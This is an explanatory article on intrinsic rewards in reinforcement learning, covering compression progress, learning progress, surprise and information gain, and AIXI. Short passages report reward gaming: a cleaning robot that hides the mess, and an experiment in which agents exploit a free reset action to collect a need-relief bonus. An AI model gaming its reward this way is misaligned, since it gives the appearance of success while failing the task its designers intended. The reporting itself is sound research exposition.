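# Intrinsic rewards from environment structure, and whether any of them is canonical for general agents

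## What an intrinsic reward is, and what would make one canonical

In artificial intelligence, an intrinsic reward is a number that an agent learns to maximize and that it computes from its own observations, actions and model of the world, without a task score from outside. For most artificial agents, a designer instead decides what the agent should achieve and writes a reward that measures it. Since the early 1990s, several researchers have proposed basing the reward on the structure of the agent's world. Their candidates include progress in compressing experience, information gained, low prediction error, and control over what happens next. These rewards are appealing partly because a formula that mentions no task might work in any environment. The question is whether any of them is canonical, meaning that a designer could give it to any general agent without making an arbitrary choice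 that changes what the agent does.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward, together with a new state. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation, and has to fill in the rest from memory or from a world model, the part of the agent that predicts or encodes its observations.

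The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.5, a reward of 8 that arrives three steps from now counts for 2. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

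Singh, Lewis and Barto note in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning theory leaves the source and nature of rewards unspecified. In practice, a designer supplies them. A robot learning to walk gets reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These rewards are extrinsic, which Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023) describe in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* as designed by an expert for one task.

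Writing a good reward is harder than it looks. If the designer also rewards the chess program for taking pieces, it may take pieces and lose the game. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides the mess instead of collecting it. Sutton and Barto describe a study in which Reddy and colleagues wanted a simulated glider to gain height. Rewarding the height gained at the end of each flight did not work. The researchers found by experiment that the glider learned best when the reward combined vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration. When reward comes only after a long series of correct actions, as in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that explores at random may never find any.

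### Intrinsic, internal and extrinsic

An intrinsic reward is one whose formula doesn't refer to the designer's task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) also requires that the formula use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, not hidden properties of the environment.

"Intrinsic" and "internal" mean different things. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* illustrates the difference with a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by its parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework serves a further end. The motive is intrinsic only if the child works because it enjoys the mathematics. For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan count a reward as intrinsic if it is computed without regard to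 what the signals mean. A drive towards surprising situations of any kind is therefore intrinsic. Hunger arises inside the body but is not intrinsic, because it depends on one particular signal meaning a need for food.

Others doubt that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can be sharply separated. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call the distinction "murky and controversial" in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis argue from evolution that the two kinds of reward lie along a continuum, with no hard and fast features separating them. Their argument has some force, since evolution gave animals a taste for both sugar and novelty, and presumably both tastes helped them leave more offspring. But we can still ask whether any intrinsic reward is canonical, because that question concerns formulas, and anyone can check whether a formula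 contains a task score.

A more practical distinction concerns what the agent does with the number. Aubret and colleagues give the usual recipe, a weighted sum:

r = α·r_int + β·r_ext

Here the intrinsic part is a bonus that helps the agent explore until it finds the task reward. If β is zero, the intrinsic reward is the agent's only goal. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes this second use as a step towards a task-independent learner. The second use is more demanding because an agent with no other reward will go on doing whatever the intrinsic reward favours, whereas a bonus is no longer needed once the agent performs the task. Multiplying an agent's only reward by ten doesn't change how it ranks behaviours, but multiplying a bonus by ten shifts the balance between exploration and the task. Using a bonus therefore requires an arbitrary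 choice of α relative to β, so a candidate for a canonical reward has to work as the agent's only goal.

### Measuring information and uncertainty

Nearly all the proposals use a few quantities from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The simplest is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to an event that then occurred. If the model assigned the event a probability of one in eight, the surprisal is 3 bits. If it assigned a probability of 1, meaning the event was certain, the surprisal is zero.

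Entropy is the average surprisal under the correct probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes about 3.32 bits. A model with the wrong probabilities will on average meet more surprisal than this, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution P from the model's distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

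For a fair coin and a model that gives heads a probability of three quarters, the divergence is about 0.21 bits per flip. The same formula measures a change in beliefs, with the later beliefs as P and the earlier ones as Q. If an agent starts with four equally likely hypotheses and ends up certain of one, the divergence is 2 bits. Exchanging P and Q in this example makes the divergence infinite, because the new Q gives zero probability to three hypotheses that have positive probability under the new P.

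Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Belikov illustrates it with an agent in the middle of a small grid that can step up, down, left or right. If the agent picks a direction at random, the next cell has an entropy of 2 bits. The action determines the next cell, so the two share 2 bits of mutual information. If wind instead blew the agent into one of the four cells at random, whatever action it took, the entropy would still be 2 bits but the mutual information would be zero.

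Unlike these quantities, Kolmogorov complexity doesn't need probabilities. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen reference machine. A string of a million zeros needs only a very short program (eighteen characters in Python). A string of a million coin flips almost always needs a program about as long as the string itself, because there are too few short programs to produce all the strings of that length. Fewer than one in a thousand of those strings has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string, and its value depends on the machine. Switching between two machines changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, the same for all strings, but a contrived choice of machine can make that amount as large as one likes.

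High surprisal can mean two quite different things. Take a fair coin, and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Before the first flip both have an entropy of 1 bit, and the first flip of either brings a surprisal of 1 bit. The fair coin then goes on at 1 bit per flip for ever, while the trick coin never surprises again. The fair coin's uncertainty is noise, which no amount of learning removes (the technical word is aleatoric). The trick coin's uncertainty is ignorance about a fixed fact, and learning does remove it (epistemic). The definition of mutual information allows an exact split:

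entropy of the next observation = entropy left over if the agent knew the fixed facts + mutual information between the observation and those facts

For the fair coin this is 1 = 1 + 0, and for the trick coin it is 1 = 0 + 1. A given agent may not be able to tell the two apart. For example, a short program produces the output of a computer's random number generator, so the output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but an agent that cannot find the program has to treat the output as noise.

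### Four tests of a canonical reward

A canonical reward should leave its designer no arbitrary choices. A choice is arbitrary if it changes behaviour and the theory behind the reward gives no reason to make it one way rather than another. The base of the logarithm is harmless because it only rescales the reward, but other choices are not. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow an intrinsic reward to use fewer sensory channels than the agent has, so the designer must choose which ones. Belikov considers a reward for the information that continuous actions carry about their results. Without noise, this reward can become infinite, and an agent can also increase it just by making larger movements. Belikov proposes capping the range of movement or adding noise, but the designer must then choose the cap or the noise level.

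The ranking of behaviours should also stay the same however the agent encodes its observations. If two agents in the same world record the same facts in different notation, and the reward leads them to behave differently, then the reward depends partly on the notation. Some plausible formulas fail this test. Suppose the reward is the size of the change in brightness from one moment to the next, and that one lamp flickers between 1 and 2 units and another between 100 and 110. On an ordinary scale, the second lamp changes ten times as much. On a logarithmic scale, which loses no information, the first lamp changes more, because its brightness doubles while the other's rises by a tenth. Mutual information avoids this particular problem, since relabelling a variable's values one for one leaves it unchanged.

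There should also be no simple trick that keeps the reward near its maximum while the agent learns nothing else about its world. Metoyer (2026) tested the effect of such a trick in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. Agents in grid puzzles received the task reward plus a bonus for relieving four artificial needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and toggling a door or box. An automated search had tuned the bonuses so that they helped the agents learn. Metoyer then trained agents from scratch with one extra action, a free reset that set every need to zero and collected the bonus. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the success rate averaged over training was 0.829 without the reset and 0.136 with it, over twenty runs each. The reward formula was the same in both conditions. The needs only supplemented the task reward in this experiment, and Oudeyer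 and Kaplan might not count them as intrinsic, but Belikov expects comparable traps for every reward based on information.

Finally, an agent that pursues the reward should become competent in many worlds. Singh, Lewis and colleagues similarly judge reward functions by success across environments. Metoyer's results show why one world is not enough. On a puzzle that played no part in the search, the tuned reward solved the task in 4 runs of 20. An older reward, whose key and door events Metoyer had coded by hand for that kind of puzzle, solved it in all 20. On a different puzzle, where the older reward had only generic events to work with, the tuned reward did better. Knowledge of a particular world helps an agent become competent there, but a canonical reward cannot contain any. (Even AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent for all computable worlds, takes its reward from outside.)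 This test is less clean than the others because someone has to choose the list of worlds and the measure of competence, and a canonical reward is supposed to avoid similar choices.

A canonical reward would not necessarily be good for people. Sutton and Barto write that, in reinforcement learning generally, matching an agent's goal to our own "remains a challenge", and making the reward canonical doesn't help with this. If a formula doesn't depend on what signals mean, it doesn't depend on whether they come from a person either. A reward that passes all four tests could still produce a dangerous agent, and a household robot could be useful with a reward that fails them all.

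### The four-room example

We can compare the proposals by hand in a small invented world with four rooms. At each time step, the agent chooses one room to visit and sees eight bits there.

| Room | What a visit shows | Two visits in a row might show |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | Eight zeros | 00000000, then 00000000 |
| Static room | Eight fresh flips of a fair coin | 01101001, then 11100010 |
| Pattern room | The same hidden string every time | 10110010, then 10110010 |
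| Switch room | Five zeros, then three switches that the agent has just set | 00000101, then 00000010 |

The pattern room's string is drawn at random before the first visit, with all 256 eight-bit strings equally likely, and never changes after that. In the switch room, the agent chooses one of eight settings for the three switches as it enters, and the last three bits always match its choice. Moving between rooms carries no penalty, what the agent does in one room does not affect the others, and there is no task reward.

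The static room contains only noise. A single visit removes the uncertainty in the pattern room, provided the agent already knows that the string will stay the same. In the simplest version of the example, the agent knows the rules of every room and lacks only the string. An agent that starts with less knowledge must learn from repeated visits that the dark room stays dark and that the static never settles into a pattern.

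## Compression progress: reward for finding new regularities

An agent that records everything it observes can store those observations in less space once it finds a regularity in them. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes an agent that looks for shorter ways to encode its whole history and receives reward in proportion to the number of bits each improvement saves. He has worked on versions of this idea since the early 1990s.

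A compressor can use a model's predictions to store each event in about as many bits as its surprisal. A model that predicts better therefore reduces the combined length of the record and the model, unless the model grows by more bits than its predictions save.

### Why reward the change in compressibility

Compression progress rewards an agent for improvement in how well it can compress its history, so the agent earns reward only from data that look irregular at first and then turn out to contain a pattern it can learn. An agent rewarded for compressibility itself would do best by staying in the dark, where a few bits describe everything it sees, while one rewarded for finding data that are hard to compress would do best by watching white noise on a screen. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*,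 calls both histories uninteresting. Neither yields lasting compression progress, because the dark soon becomes as compressible as it will ever be and the noise never becomes compressible.

Schmidhuber's first curious agents, from 1990, received reward for raw prediction error, on the assumption that a model with large errors would improve. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he points out that this fails in a partly random world, because the agent keeps returning to places where its predictions will always be bad. Rewarding error also gives the agent no reason to learn the easy parts of a world before the hard ones. He therefore rewarded improvement in the model instead. In his implementation, one neural network predicted the next input and a second learned how reliable those predictions were in each situation. The reward was the change in the second network's estimate. In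 a random place the errors stay large, but the estimate stabilizes, so the reward falls toward zero.

Schmidhuber tested this agent in a two-dimensional world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The agent gained this advantage by avoiding states where it had nothing to learn, so we should expect a smaller advantage in a world with few such states.

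An agent can also learn to expect progress in places it has never visited. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) imagines a world where every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The best policy is to keep opening new red boxes, and an ordinary reinforcement learner can discover this from the rewards alone.

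Schmidhuber calls the compressibility of some data their "subjective beauty" and its rate of change their "interestingness". If B(D, t) is minus the number of bits that an observer needs at time t to encode the data D, then the interestingness is

I(D, t) = ∂B(D, t)/∂t

Both quantities depend on the observer. A mathematician may find a proof beautiful for life, but will find it interesting only while still learning why it is so short.

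### The formal scheme

The agent's history h(≤t) contains every observation, action and reward up to time t. Schmidhuber wants the agent to keep all of it, because it is the agent's only source of information about the world. He estimates that half the storage capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution.

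A compressor p is a program that reproduces this history. The simplest measure of its cost is its length in bits:

C(p, h) = l(p)

The length includes any data that the program has to store literally because it cannot predict them. No compressor can cost less than the Kolmogorov complexity of the history. A second measure also counts the running time τ:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h)

Here halving the running time offsets one extra bit of program length, so a program that is 10 bits longer than another scores better if it runs more than 1,024 times as fast. Both measures penalize larger models. This matters because a program that memorized the whole history would make no prediction errors on it but would explain nothing.

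The reward is the old compressor's cost minus the new one's:

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1))

The old and new compressors have to be tested on the same history. If the old one were tested only on the earlier, shorter history, eight new coin flips would look like a loss of 8 bits, even though the agent's model was as good as before. Schmidhuber allows other ways of comparing the two results, but subtraction is the most obvious.

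Subtraction also makes the rewards of a lifetime add up neatly:

total reward = length of the first compressor + bits that each observation added on arrival − length of the final description

Data therefore yield reward only if they take many bits to store when they arrive and fewer later. Noise yields no reward because it never becomes more compressible, and darkness yields none because it takes few bits from the start. An encrypted stream whose key arrived at the end would yield a large reward.

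Re-encoding a whole history takes time, and the world does not wait for it. Schmidhuber therefore runs two processes side by side. The controller, which picks the actions, repeats these steps:

1. Use the history to choose an action, and carry it out.
2. Record the observation that follows.
3. Check whether the compressor process has sent a reward, and count the reward as zero if it hasn't.
4. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm update the controller.

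Meanwhile the compressor process repeats its own steps, each of which may last for many of the controller's:

1. Take a copy of the history so far, and keep the current compressor as the old one.
2. Measure the old compressor's cost on that copy.
3. Run a learning algorithm on the copy to look for a better compressor.
4. Measure the new compressor's cost on the same copy.
5. Send the difference to the controller as reward, and start again.

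The reward may arrive long after the action that produced the useful data, so it is hard for the controller to work out which action led to it.

The controller should maximize the expected sum of all rewards until the end of the agent's life at time T:

u(t) = E[r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t)]

Schmidhuber uses no discount factor, which he regards as a distortion of the real rewards. The expectation depends on how the world works, which the agent doesn't know. In theory, the agent can use a weighted mixture of all the environments that a computer program could describe. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, calculates the average reward of each possible sequence of actions under this mixture, takes the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the calculation after the next observation. With compression progress as its reward, AIXI would be an optimally curious agent. No computer can run it,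 because the mixture has infinitely many members. Schmidhuber also describes a computable alternative, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it finds a proof that the rewrite will increase its expected reward.

Either agent would be optimal only relative to a given compressor and a given algorithm for improving it. Schmidhuber's framework deliberately leaves both to the designer. Different observations in the same world will count as interesting depending on whether the compressor is a linear predictor or a large neural network. Schmidhuber accepts this because he regards interestingness as subjective, but it is a problem for a canonical reward because the choice of compressor changes the agent's behaviour.

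### The reward in the four rooms

In the four-room example, the agent starts with a compressor that stores every bit literally. After two visits to a room, the agent has stored 16 bits, and the compressor process then searches for a rule.

| Room | Description after two visits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | The rule "always zeros" | 16 bits, less the cost of the rule |
| Static room | All 16 bits | 0 |
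| Pattern room | The rule "always the same" and the 8-bit string | 8 bits, less the cost of the rule |
| Switch room | The rule "five zeros, then the switches as set" | 16 bits, less the cost of the rule |

The switch room gives as much reward as the dark room because the history already contains the agent's actions, and the compressor can copy the last three bits from them. If the rule for the pattern room takes more than 8 bits to state, that room gives no reward until the third visit, when the saving rises to 16 bits minus the length of the rule.

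Once the compressor has learned a room's rule, later visits to that room give no reward, because the old and new compressors predict them equally well. An agent that visits each of the three regular rooms twice therefore collects about 40 bits, minus the bits needed to encode the three rules, and after that it has no reason to prefer one room to another. Schmidhuber considers this an advantage when there is also an external reward, because curiosity fades once there is nothing left to learn, while the need for food continues. But if this reward is the agent's only goal, it soon stops guiding the agent's choices in a small world.

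The size of the reward also depends on when the compressor learns. If it searched for rules only after ten visits, the reward for the pattern room would be 72 bits instead of 8, minus the bits needed to store the rule in either case, although the agent would end up knowing the same thing. A slow learner gets more reward because it has more inefficiently stored data to compress.

An agent that knew every room's rule from the start, but not the hidden string, would receive no reward in any room. It would learn the string on its first visit to the pattern room, but the string takes up 8 bits in the record both before and after the agent learns it. Compression progress therefore rewards an agent for discovering that the string repeats, but not for learning what the string is.

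### Science, art and jokes

Schmidhuber believes that the same drive explains much of human culture. In his account, physicists look for short programs that reproduce their observations, each time seeking a law that compresses the data a little better than the last. Newton's law of gravity is short and greatly compresses the records of falling apples, and Einstein's general relativity compresses them further by explaining deviations from Newton's predictions. A discovery, in this account, is an unusually large improvement in compression.

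Music works similarly. A song we have just heard ten times is too predictable to be interesting, and a song with an unfamiliar rhythm and tonality may seem like noise. We prefer one that contains a pattern we are about to grasp. Schmidhuber suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because fewer listeners can find its structure, and that listeners who have studied it tend to like it more. He has also drawn a woman's face whose main features lie on a simple grid, formed by dividing the sides of a square into sixteen equal parts. He found the grid after hundreds of failed attempts and reports that finding it was extremely rewarding.

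His example of a joke is the statement that the "Four Big F's" drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects a fourth F, so the last word takes extra bits to store. The fun is the reduction in bits a moment later, when the reader sees how the word fits the pattern after all.

These explanations are plausible but hard to test. Nobody knows what compressor a listener has, so the theory can fit almost any taste by assuming suitable earlier knowledge. Schmidhuber proposes a better test, in which people learn to predict sequences and rate how much they enjoy it. If the theory is right, they should enjoy it most when their predictions are improving fastest, and stop enjoying it once their predictions are perfect.

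Schmidhuber acknowledges that his scheme assumes in advance that compressing the history is good, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". An agent like AIXI would not need this assumption, since it could find out whether curiosity helps it gain external reward. Real agents have limited computing time and may hardly ever receive external reward, so he would build curiosity in from the start. He concedes that one can always design a world in which curiosity does harm, and relies on the real world being "benign enough". This is a good argument for curiosity as a means to other goals, but it gives less support to an agent with no other goals, because that agent would never use what it learned for anything else.

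### Learning progress, a practical relative

Measuring progress on the whole history takes more computation as the history grows. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) acknowledges that he knew of no experiment that had used such a measure. His own earlier agents used approximations. In a system he developed between 1997 and 2002, two opposing modules proposed experiments in the form of small programs and bet on the results. The winner took the loser's bet, so each module gained by finding regularities that the other had not yet learned.

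Roboticists more often use learning progress, which is the fall in a model's prediction error. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built it into a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot divides the situations it meets into regions, keeps track of its prediction errors in each, and prefers actions that it expects to bring the most progress. In a typical version,

learning progress = average error over an earlier period − average error over a recent period

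Like Schmidhuber's reward, this keeps the robot away from situations that are too predictable or too unpredictable. Schmidhuber objects that the method looks only one step ahead, so a small gain now outweighs much larger gains later, but he thinks that dividing situations into regions may make learning more robust. Oudeyer and colleagues in turn criticized his 1991 agent for comparing the error just before and just after a single experience, which they thought might make it sensitive to chance. He replied that in a random state these changes in error cancel out over time.

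In the static room, an agent that guesses the eight bits gets four wrong on average, but the number of errors typically differs by about 2 between two visits by chance alone. If the agent instead compares two averages, each over 100 visits, the typical difference is about 0.2. Longer averaging periods remove most of the false progress but also make the agent slower to detect real progress, so the designer has to choose their length.

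Learning progress also ranks the rooms differently from compression progress. If the agent starts by guessing at random, its errors fall from four to zero in the dark room, the pattern room and the switch room, so learning progress gives the same reward in all three. Compression progress gives less reward in the pattern room because the agent must keep storing the string. And if learning progress uses only recent data, an agent can forget an old skill without penalty and earn reward again for relearning it. A measure that covers the whole history would count the forgetting as a loss.

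*MAGELLAN* (2025) applies this idea to agents built on language models, using predictions of learning progress to guide them as they choose among many possible goals.

### Forecasting the next breakthrough

An agent can measure compression progress only after it has done the work, but a system that generates its own problems or training data has to decide beforehand which ones to work on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, therefore define interestingness as the compression progress an agent can expect from further work. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent already learned to estimate something similar from experience. But such estimates are hard to learn, because what is interesting changes as the agent learns, and finding the true value for one example may require a full round of training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask whether,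 in principle, past progress carries any information about future progress.

One formulation appends a new object to the agent's compressed history and treats the result as one string. If the object is noise, the agent gains nothing from it. If the object has a pattern of its own, the agent can shorten the object's description. In the most interesting case, the object and the history help explain each other, so the agent can describe them together much more briefly than separately.

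The length of the shortest program that produces the string depends on how long the program is allowed to run. If the time is very short, the program has to contain the string literally. With more time, shorter but slower programs become available, so the length falls in steps until it reaches the Kolmogorov complexity. Each drop is a breakthrough that requires a certain amount of computing. The agent has seen how the length falls up to some time limit and wants to know whether it will drop again.

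Herrmann and Schmidhuber answer this in general by measuring computing effort with the Busy Beaver function. BB(i) is the largest number of steps that any i-bit program can run before it halts, and effort level i means BB(i) steps. Suppose the last drop came at level m, the agent has now looked as far as level t, and its shortest description has k bits. The stagnation length is t − m.

The proof counts strings. A string whose last drop comes at level m has about m bits of structure and k − m bits of patternless detail. Different details give different strings, so about 2^(k−m) strings fit a curve that never drops again. A later drop requires at least t bits of structure, which leaves room for only about 2^(k−t) strings. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, then

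P(another drop) ≈ 2^−(t−m)

Each further level without a drop halves the chance of another drop, so ten such levels reduce it about a thousandfold. The formula omits a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length, so it is informative only when the stagnation length is well above the logarithm of the string's length.

Expected progress also depends on which strings the world tends to produce, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three assumptions about this. The length prior treats all strings of the same length as equally likely, as if someone were typing at random. The algorithmic prior treats strings as the output of randomly typed programs, so it favours strings with short descriptions. If g = k − t is the room left for further compression, another drop is about g − 1 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected saving from a drop is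 g/2 bits instead of 2. Expected progress is therefore larger by a factor of about g(g − 1)/4, which is about 2,500 with 100 bits of room left.

The third assumption, the speed prior, also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. It gives almost no chance of another drop, because each further level on the Busy Beaver scale takes so much longer than the one before. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe this result as partly an artefact of their scale, which consists mostly of running times that no physical computer could reach.

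They therefore also tested the forecast on three simple kinds of computer, running every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps:

| System | How it computes | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-tag system | Reads the first symbol of a word, deletes the first two symbols, and appends a string that depends on the symbol read | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates each cell in a row of 512 from its own state and its two neighbours' states | About 34 million |
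| Brainfuck | Runs programs in a tiny language, here with seven instructions | About 2.3 billion |

When several programs produced the same output at different speeds, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could plot the actual curve of description length against running time. In all three systems, the average remaining progress shrank as the time since the last breakthrough grew, and it was largest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, the expected remaining progress was higher than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly. The pattern therefore also appears at feasible running times, but these experiments didn't test whether it holds for images, text or a robot's experience, because all the data came from very short programs.

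The practical advice is to work on whatever has yielded progress most recently. In the theory, the size and number of past breakthroughs hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that practical methods, including *MAGELLAN*'s, often use the size of the latest progress. The advice to follow recent progress will sometimes be wrong. For example, the digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, and an agent that gave up after a long stagnation would miss the short program that generates them. Such strings exist for every possible curve, but they are rare under all three priors.

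The choice of prior can also change what the agent does. Suppose one object has stagnated for 40 levels and has 20 bits of room left, while another has stagnated for 43 levels and has 200 bits of room. If the factors the formula omits are equal, expected progress under the length prior is eight times as high for the first object, while under the algorithmic prior it is about 13 times as high for the second. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that a mature agent would learn different priors for different domains, such as one for noisy recordings and another for mathematical proofs. They also suspect that in subjects such as biology or the weather, where each discovery tends to uncover new puzzles, a long record of steady progress predicts future progress better than the date of the last breakthrough. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such subjects.

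## Seeking surprise and seeking information

The simplest reward for curiosity is the agent's own prediction error, which Schmidhuber tried in 1990 and soon abandoned. The agent predicts its next observation and receives more reward the more wrong it was. If its model gives probabilities, surprisal is a natural measure of the error. The reward takes little extra computation, since the agent has to calculate its errors anyway to train the model. In a deterministic world, it also tends to lead the agent somewhere useful, because the reward falls as the agent learns to predict the places it visits, and the agent moves on.

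Rewarding surprise fails when there is noise, as Schmidhuber pointed out. Researchers now usually illustrate the problem with a "noisy TV", a screen of random static whose thousandth frame brings as much reward as the first.

Two popular methods make the screen less attractive. The first, the intrinsic curiosity module from 2017, trains a neural network to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. The network needs only the features of the scene that the agent's actions affect, so it can drop the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind. A second network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its squared error is the reward. Static that the agent can't influence therefore stops producing reward. But the screen can still produce reward if the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel. A changed picture then reveals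 that the agent pressed the button, so the features have to include some information about the picture, and the second network can't predict which picture will come next.

Random network distillation, from 2018, passes each observation through a neural network with fixed random weights and trains a second network to reproduce the output. The reward is the second network's error, which is large for unfamiliar observations and doesn't depend on predicting the future. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is always a right answer to learn. The static room can show only 256 different observations, so the second network eventually learns them all and the reward fades. A screen with a million pixels almost never shows the same static twice, so the reward there lasts until the second network can reproduce the outputs for static it hasn't seen before. Neither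 method measures whether the agent has learned anything about its world.

### From prediction error to information gain

Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, rewarded changes in the agent's estimates instead. Their agent lives in a world with a limited number of states and counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. Dividing by the number of trials gives estimated probabilities p̂. The reward for one more trial is the total change in these estimates:

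D = Σ |p̂(after) − p̂(before)|

If an action has led to the same state in three trials out of four and does so again, the estimated probabilities move from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the reward is 0.1. After n trials, one more changes the estimates by roughly 1/n, so the reward shrinks over time even when the outcomes are pure noise.

In the first experiment, the agent could choose among ten actions in each of ten states. The first nine states were deterministic, and in each of them only one action led to the next state. In the tenth, every action led to a random state, so almost everything worth learning was there. For several thousand steps, the curious agent's model was worse than that of an agent acting at random. By 16,384 steps it was better, and after 262,144 its remaining error was about a third of the random agent's. In a similar world with 100 states and 100 actions, the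 curious agent needed 26 million steps to learn nearly all the probabilities, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion. It learned faster by going straight to the noisiest state, which was worth visiting because the agent didn't yet know the probabilities there.

However, the formula gives no reward for the first trial of an action, because there is no earlier estimate to compare with the new one. In the pattern room, the agent would learn the whole string without any reward. It would get none on its first visit, and none on its second because the estimate would have stopped changing by then.

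Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, close this gap with a Bayesian agent, which has a probability for every possible answer before it sees any data. Let h be the history so far, a the action, o the observation that follows, and θ the fixed facts about the environment that the agent doesn't know. The information gain from an observation is the divergence of the agent's new beliefs from its old ones:

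g = D( p(θ | h, a, o) ‖ p(θ | h) )

Before acting, the agent can average the information gain over the observations it might see. This average is exactly the mutual information between the next observation and the unknown facts, I(O; θ | h, a). It is the part of the observation's entropy due to ignorance rather than noise.

The gains from successive observations add up to the total gain only in expectation. Suppose a coin lands heads either three times in four or once in four, and the agent thinks both equally likely. A head raises its belief in the first possibility to 75%, a gain of 0.19 bits. If a tail follows, the agent returns to even odds, which counts as a gain of another 0.21 bits. It has now collected 0.40 bits, but its beliefs are the same as at the start. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) instead uses the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which would give plus 0.19 bits and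 then minus 0.19. The two definitions have the same expected value, so an agent that plans ahead will rank its plans the same way under either.

Planning ahead matters because the agent may have to cross a dull region to reach an informative one. Sun and colleagues define the value of an action with τ steps left as its own expected gain plus the best that can follow:

q(τ, h, a) = g(a | h) + E[ max over a′ of q(τ − 1, hao, a′) ]

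An agent that always takes the highest-value action provably maximizes the information it can expect to gather over its lifetime. This answers Schmidhuber's complaint about curious robots that look only one step ahead, but finding that action takes a lot of computation. The four-room example has eleven actions (three rooms, plus eight settings in the switch room) and up to 256 observations, so each further step of planning multiplies the number of possible sequences by up to 2,816, giving as many as 22 billion or so after three steps.

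Practical systems therefore approximate information gain. *VIME* (2016) keeps a probability distribution over the weights of a neural network that predicts the next state, and adds an estimate of the information gained about those weights to the task reward. In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021) measure the change in beliefs about a compact internal summary of the situation instead of the weights. This needs far less computation, and in their tests random transitions did not disrupt the agent. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that older bonuses for rarely visited states, calculated by counting visits, also amount to information gain for a suitable Bayesian learner.

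### AIXI and its beliefs

A Bayesian agent can learn only facts that its hypotheses cover. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model whose predictions depend only on whether a hidden number is positive or negative. However long an agent with this model explores, it will learn nothing about the number except its sign. For a general agent, the obvious remedy is to include every hypothesis that a computer program could express, as AIXI does.

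AIXI starts by giving each computable environment ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. Its prediction for the next observation e is the weighted average of all their predictions:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

After each observation, AIXI multiplies the weight of every environment by ν(e)/ξ(e), the probability that environment gave the observation divided by the weighted average across all environments. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with eight times the weight of one that takes 13. If the 13-bit environment then correctly predicts three bits with certainty, while the 10-bit one gives each a probability of 1/2, their weights become equal. AIXI then plans for the highest expected reward under the updated weights.

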